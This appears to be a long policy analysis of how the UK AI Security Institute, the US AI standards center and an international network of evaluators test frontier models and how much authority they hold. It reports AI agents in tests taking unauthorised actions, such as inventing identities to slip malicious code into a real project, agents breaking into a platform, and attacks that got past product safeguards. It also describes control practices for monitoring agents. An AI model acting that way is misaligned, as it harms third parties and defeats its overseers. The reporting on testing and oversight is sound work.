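In late July 2026, AI agents in the institute's own tests took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' protections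 against hacking. It published a report on the incident in August, then described its security changes and analysed the agents' behaviour in October. The institute was more open about the incident than ministers had been about access, but the decision to disclose was its own.

Parliament has had trouble getting answers from the institute. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and work. The institute eventually offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The delay may have been disorganisation during a busy summer, but a regulator created by statute would probably have had to report to Parliament on a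 fixed schedule.

### The letter to the prime minister

The institute has had more visible influence on ministers than on developers. On 28 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks of AI. The next day the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent him a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

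They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

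On Monday Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and had the institute publish it that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The institute's new task is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027. He asked companies to be open about their work and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not say he would require either.

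The institute published the Zero Energy results on Tuesday, though Burnham had seen them before he spoke to MPs. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### The bill that has not come

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not name a bill. According to ControlAI, the government's response to an official plan for AI later promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. By December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill, and LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*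 (2025) blamed competing priorities.

Pressure for legislation grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. By the end of that month, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in *Guardrails for growth* are a good guide to what such a bill might contain, as is the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a regulator.

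Narayan has not ruled out a law, but has given several reasons for waiting. In July he mainly argued that the voluntary system worked, and that ministers should judge any change by whether it would get Britain better access. That argument has been weaker since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though Britain might not have got access to that model even with a law.

He also argued that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models, which are increasingly available to anyone. The institute's research gives this some support. In 2026 it found that two leading downloadable models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a closed model might therefore delay the spread of an ability only by months. But that delay could still help the people repairing the software that such a model can attack.

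The weakest reason for not legislating came in the autumn, when Narayan said at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer quoted in Breese's article thought this overstated English law, which generally leaves it to copyright owners to sue. Copyright law would also do nothing about models trained abroad, which are the ones the institute tests.

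Burnham's announcements of 30 November did not include a frontier AI bill. The government does plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill might limit the damage from an AI attack, but it would not give the institute a right to test models.

### Where the institute stands

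The institute has reached the first step of the scale with British ministers, and probably the second. The National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister both acted on its findings without re-examining them. It is harder to tell whether the institute changed what they wanted. In February Narayan welcomed the world's move away from "abstract, very long-term questions" about AI and towards the harms people were already experiencing. By November the prime minister was putting human control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and quoting the institute to explain why.

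Other events also contributed. Burnham had taken office in July, and AI agents had since broken into several real systems. In the week before the letter, a cyberattack that Burnham said used AI tools shut down online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. The institute's warning probably mattered because it explained events that ministers could already see.

The institute has fully reached the first step with developers, but only partly reached the second. Developers ask for its view and fix flaws that it can demonstrate, but they decide whether to release. It has not reached the third step, because Anthropic went without its tests and suffered no identified loss. No British law or licence requires developers to use its tests, and it has no powers of its own.

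The most plausible reason companies routinely cooperate is that the institute's findings are useful to them, as the first view would predict. But a company that mainly wanted those findings would presumably have allowed more time for testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The threat of legislation does not explain the cooperation well. In 2024 MPs worried that the institute could not get access to some models, and by July 2026 it was testing all the recent core models from three companies, although the promised bill was no closer. Publicity cannot be the whole reason, since the government often refuses to say which models the institute has tested.

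The borrowed-power view better explains the limits on the institute's access. When the American government wanted its own agencies to go first, Britain had no law to invoke and had to persuade Washington. The institute's skill at testing probably helped, since there was little point in lobbying for access to models it could not evaluate well, but the American government made the decision.

People who object to authority without law have more reason to worry about the institute's influence on ministers than about its influence on developers. Developers can ignore its advice, and the public can at least see what they release. Ministers may base policy on findings that the institute keeps private, and MPs have no statutory right to a regular account of its work. If other governments adopt the standards it is now writing for the G20, the institute could reach the fourth step abroad while developers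 remain free to refuse its tests at home.

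## Can an evaluator without a statute withstand its own government? The US record

British ministers cannot make developers cooperate with the UK AISI, but they have funded it generously and quoted its findings. The American center had good access to developers but lost its standing with its own government. In May 2026 it had testing agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. By November it had no permanent head, it had stopped publishing its assessments of models, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House. The administration did not have to change any law to do this, because no law had ever set out the center's job.

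### Three names and five developers

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, as part of the standards agency NIST, which is not a regulator. In August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. They gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other leading developers were not part of them.

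In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the center kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center got its third name after President Donald Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026.

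Developers had practical reasons to value the center. In 2025 it found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks online, and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account. As with the UK AISI's findings, the quick repair is evidence that the center was useful, but not that it had authority.

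On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often hand over versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Lutnick had also made the center the industry's main government contact for testing. But the agreements were voluntary, and the secretary could easily withdraw the role he had assigned to the center.

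### From April to November 2026

The first sign of trouble came in April, before the May announcement. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, and he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares for the job. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The Commerce Department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), was that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it picked someone else. On either account, the administration could replace the head of the center within days and did not have to explain itself to Congress.

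The new director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall announced the May agreements, but within a week the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error page and later to the center's home page, and that neither the department nor the White House explained the removal. The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing models.

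Commerce Department officials and national security aides were arguing at the time over who should evaluate AI, a dispute one person called a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The White House had proposed putting an evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials resisted. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos, according to Defense One (2026).

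In June the national security side won the dispute over publication. White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that officials were worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But an evaluator can publish its conclusions and leave out the details of an attack.

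One objection came from the president's own party. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asked Cairncross to let the center publish its research where possible. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted that the NSA should have a role but argued that open findings help other researchers. He pointed to the center's reports warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In August other members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the center had still not resumed them.

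Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department said the appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director in the coming weeks, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. Also in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The named participants included the Commerce Department but not the center, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

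In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

### Guidance without assessments

The center has continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it released ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The document covers incidents in which the AI system causes the harm, whereas ordinary cybersecurity rules treat a computer system as the victim. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases where agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break limits set by their operator. Cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden command do not count, because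 someone instructed it.

According to National Law Review, the practices include assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a company's security settings, keeping logs that agents cannot alter, and checking an agent's behaviour with models from a different family. After an incident, companies should not restart until they have verified that the repaired controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did.

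These practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would move the document towards the fourth step of the scale without any action by Congress. California's SB 53 offers another route for federal guidance on incident reporting, but this document probably isn't strict enough to qualify because it leaves reports to the center voluntary.

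On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task, such as planning an attack, with an AI model than without one. The center is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Basel Committee also took public comments on its drafts.

The administration has therefore restricted reports on named models but allowed general guidance. A report on a named model might show that the government had restricted a fairly safe model or approved a dangerous one, while general guidance does not criticise any company or contradict any decision.

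### Who decided to withdraw Anthropic's models

The June 2026 export controls are the best test of the center's influence inside the government. If officials had treated the center as an authority on dangerous models, they would have wanted its findings before acting and found it awkward to act without them.

By the White House's account, reported in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration warned Anthropic early in June after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model for the general public with extra safeguards. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed controls in a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

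The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

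The center had some involvement. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it. On the Monday after the letter, Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But Transformer, which describes the center as only "peripherally involved", attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

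The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not mention any test that the model had first failed and then passed. The center's work may have influenced the private discussions, but judging by the published accounts, it reached at most the first step of the scale, as a body that officials consulted and felt free to ignore.

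Distance from legal power does not explain this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export controls, belongs to the same department as the center. Without a new law, Lutnick could have told the bureau to ask the center for a report before restricting any model.

Even the bureau's legal power was doubtful in this case. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but covered foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who prompts a model and reads the reply never receives the model itself, so the company may not have exported anything. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government might reply that foreign companies can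 copy a model's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers. A technology company sued on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied with the letter at once. An official with contestable legal power therefore stopped a release overnight, which the center could not have done even with much better evidence.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government influenced another release without using any legal power. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July the administration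 let OpenAI release the model broadly.

OpenAI gave up something it wanted because officials asked, which is a kind of evidence of authority that the center and the UK AISI have lacked. But those officials do not seem to have been the center's evaluators. AlgeriaTech reports that the center ran the review under a framework that Trump established on 2 June. That account is doubtful, because Trump's order of that date only asked agencies to design a framework, and they did not finish it until August. Transformer's reporting puts the center on the margins of this decision too. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several weaknesses that the UK AISI found and none from the American center, though the center may have reported some privately.

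In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. This applies the borrowed-power view within one country. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, since it sells to the government and had been discussing the model with officials before launch. The timing makes it plausible that the threat contributed to its cooperation, but OpenAI has not said that it acted out of fear.

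### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump's order of 2 June moved much of the center's work to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, they had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days.

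The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the offices that the three lead agencies must consult, and the order does not mention the center. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

The new process is also narrower than the center's testing. It covers models based on their cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but poor at hacking could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and that the order provides no new money.

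The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measurements it uses or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had lost access to new American models for 17 days that autumn. The framework fails the first of De Mooy's tests, which requires published thresholds.

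The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the system is licensing in practice, because the government decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. He accepts that an administration may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review. His main worry is favouritism, because a secret process would let an administration approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily detect such abuse.

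The framework has probably reached the third step of the five-step scale with American developers. It has no legal force of its own, but those developers have seen what the government can do to a company that displeases it. The center gained none of this authority, although its technical staff are probably among the people best able to advise on using it.

On 4 October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to him and Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and one official each from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four runs the center or NIST. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated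 Press that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside questions about consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### Promises the Federal Trade Commission could enforce

In the same few weeks the White House turned to private auditors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. News reports refer to a "White House Accord" from the end of September. These are almost certainly the same document, since both are voluntary agreements with the same group of companies, became public at about the same time, and require outside auditors. Press accounts also mention a promise to stop AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways, which would fit under the commitment's heading of internal controls.

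By Cato's account, each company promises four things:

1. It will have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. It will give an internal team the power to make those controls work.
3. It will have an external auditor check the first two promises.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The agreement itself has no penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could impose some. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never hires an auditor may have broken that law. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. But many cases end in a settlement, which becomes a legal order that often lasts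 20 years, and the FTC can seek fines if the company breaks that order. A voluntary promise can thus become binding, much as a developer's published framework does under California's SB 53.

This works best for promises that are easy to check. The FTC could easily tell if a company had no auditor, but it would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", because the agreement does not define the word or say who decides. Cato, which generally welcomes the agreement, asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. It also worries that the government could punish a company through export controls instead. Ferguson's two roles are a further problem, because he would enforce the promises while helping to lead a group whose purpose is to keep America ahead.

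The auditors are not a substitute for the center's tests, either. Like those in Illinois, they check a company's controls and not its models, and the company chooses them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. The public parts of the agreement do not specify that role. The center could tell auditors how to test a model, but the companies have not promised to use its methods.

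### Bills to write the center into law

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative group that supports Trump, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the center has neither a statute nor proper funding. It fears that a future administration could impose diversity programs on the center. Critics of the present administration fear political interference from the right. Both concerns are reasons to define the center's work in law. Two proposals would do that, and Transformer reported on their status in July 2026.

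| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $20 million | $100 million |
| Place in government | Stays in NIST, with a study of moving it | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| Role | Writes the center's existing tasks into law | Adds the licensing and oversight of private bodies that audit AI models |
| Effect on developers | Testing stays voluntary | They must have a licensed auditor but need not follow its recommendations |
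| Status | The House Science Committee worked on the text in late June | Nobody had formally introduced it by mid-July |

By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed either one. Most Democrats objected to the second proposal because of a provision that would override state AI laws, though lawmakers have tried to pass parts of it separately.

The center has about $15 million this year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Some members of the Science Committee wanted to authorise much more than $20 million, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The $100 million in the larger proposal would put the center slightly ahead of the UK AISI in funding.

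The smaller bill would make the center harder to abolish, and a permanent body might attract more staff, but it is less clear that the bill would have prevented what happened in 2026. To stop the White House from suppressing reports, a law would have to require the center to publish them, except for dangerous details. To give the center influence over a decision like the one in June, the law would have to require the Commerce Department to obtain the center's assessment before restricting a model and to explain why if it departs from that assessment. A fixed term might have protected Burns, although the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. Transformer's account of the bill includes none of these protections.

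Other bills concern the government's power over models more directly. The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of the problems the controls exposed. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a 2025 civil rights bill that would require companies to evaluate certain AI models before deployment. Such a law would give evaluators work whichever agency employed them.

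The center has influential allies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and Republicans such as Budd have defended its research. But they have mostly acted separately, unlike the coalition Harvey Wiley built for the food and drug law, and several spoke up only after the White House had sidelined the center.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some people told the Associated Press that the informal reporting arrangement could help the center, because bringing its officials closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its distance from the president had not protected it in the spring of 2026, when it was a small office inside a standards agency and the White House removed its director and silenced its reports. Its staff were also absent from most of the discussions that decided what happened to Anthropic's models. An adviser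 with regular access to the president's aides might at least have told them what the tests had found.

The British example gives this argument some support. The UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, served as the institute's interim director. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across its government than the American center. But the UK AISI publishes many of its findings, so outsiders can sometimes see when ministers ignore them. The American center now reports privately to the White House, whose officials stopped its public assessments. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry, and without published reports, outsiders would not know.

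Developers might also become less open. They have been giving the center models with the safeguards removed, on the understanding that the testing helps them improve their products. Since June they have known that a reported weakness can lead the same department to take a model off the market within days. If the center's findings go straight to the White House, a cautious company may prefer to show its flaws to a private auditor it can dismiss. There is no public evidence yet that any developer has reduced its cooperation for this reason.

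The promised benefits had not arrived by November either. When the Associated Press reported the arrangement, the center's yearly allocation was still $10 million, and Raman was still running it alongside the rest of NIST.

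## Can evaluators in different countries act together?

The American center's troubles came from its own government, so evaluators might be safer if they worked across borders. A test that several countries shared could survive a policy change in any one of them. It could also spare developers from facing a different test in each market and give small countries results they could not produce alone.

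Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four aims: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies every aim with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides how much to share. It sets up no secretariat or voting rule, and it does not oblige members to accept one another's results.

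The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". A shared test would solve that coordination problem. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, but this gave it no authority over the other members.

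*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that the network needs a secretariat to standardise evaluations, handle admissions and secure funding. One option it suggests is rotating the secretariat among the members.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises, mainly on how to test models. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public sets of school maths problems and reading-comprehension questions, some of which the text did not answer. The institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same scores, though the sets were probably too easy to distinguish the best models.

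| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Why the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Different limits on the length of answers, and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text |
| Maths, after joint checking | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Small differences remained |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | Different instructions to the model |

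*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the three teams traced the maths gap to a technical problem by meeting weekly and sharing their code and the model's answers. The reading gap arose because the Americans chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. None of the three scores was wrong, but if a law had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. In a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluators who worked least on their instructions would make the model look safest.

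The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and members with speakers of each language checked the responses. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. On average, reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not identify which model scored higher.

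The reviewers also checked the grades an AI model had given the same responses, and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the model's grade reflected only the warning. South Korea's four reviewers also sometimes disagreed sharply with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked again.

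Other differences were legal. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Better measurement cannot settle such a case, because countries' laws differ on what counts as harm.

The British institute led a separate set of hacking tests in the same exercise. This time the members agreed on instructions and software in advance, so they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards. This supports the view that cooperation grows from useful work. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

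The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In the half on fraud and leaks of private information, the better agent behaved safely in no more than about 57% of tasks in any language, according to the UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One of the two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time, and the other about 28%.

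In the hacking half of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two downloadable models on two public sets of tasks, with ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that most changes made little difference and that the choice of task set mattered most. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, but the full report and the UK AISI's summary name different models.

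Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A broken hacking task makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so a shared test can spread one institute's mistake to every country that relies on it.

### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three and ran models in each. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented model run in any exercise. The records may leave out some work, and they don't show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

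This division of labour saves money, but it leaves some members without the means to check results they doubt. The AI graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had no recorded control over the Kiswahili grader, and India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, is not a member of the network.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used the American center's version of one of the hacking task sets. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise as of October 2026. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued that the American withdrawal from joint testing had made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

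No member of the network is publicly known to have accepted another's result in place of its own. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, but each ran its own tests. Members did rely on Singapore to run the models in the network's exercises, but no government was using the results to make a decision.

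### Guidance for other evaluators

The network has been more productive at writing guidance. In February 2026 it published eight areas of agreement, including that evaluators should set a clear objective before testing and report uncertainty, according to the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose about their methods or how flexible a reporting template should be.

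The first full guide followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers with software. The network tells them to check automated grades against human judgment, and to record every change they make to a test and how it affected the score. These steps should prevent another unexplained gap like the one in reading comprehension.

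The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps people do harm, which are the kinds of testing that have made the UK AISI influential. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although that was one of the network's four founding aims. Members can agree fairly easily on how to keep good records, but agreeing on what a result means could commit them to calling a company's product dangerous. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will give particular attention to agents next.

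The guide is evidence that the network exists in more than name. It builds on American guidance, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the network's earlier list. So the United States stayed in the discussions about method, although it left the joint tests.

The network has reached the first step on the five-step scale, since the EU's code of practice names it as an example of a source of information on risks. It has partly reached the second among its own members, who adopted common software and instructions after the first exercise. There is no evidence yet that governments or developers outside the network follow its guide by default. It is well short of the third step, because the United States skipped an exercise without any identifiable loss. The EU code could help it reach the fourth, but the code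 does not adopt any of the network's documents.

### A member with legal powers

Only one member, the EU AI Office, can compel a developer to do anything. It began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Power | What the AI Office can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Require documents, including the developer's own test results | It must state its legal basis and purpose |
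| Testing | Demand access to a model, including its source code, and test it or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents must be insufficient, or it must be investigating a risk to the EU as a whole |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk requires a serious and substantiated concern from the testing |
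| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

These powers could support a shared test. Suppose the network agreed on a way to measure how well a model breaks into computer systems. The AI Office could treat the network's test as one of the state-of-the-art methods that the Act requires. It could ask developers for their results and run the test itself if it doubted them. It might also appoint people from another member's institute, since the Act's criteria for outside experts concern their skill and independence from AI companies. A developer that had already taken the test for the AI Office would gain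 little by refusing to take it for the Japanese or Canadian institute. The network would then have legal power behind its test, much as the FATF has legal power behind its standards through the regulators who fine banks.

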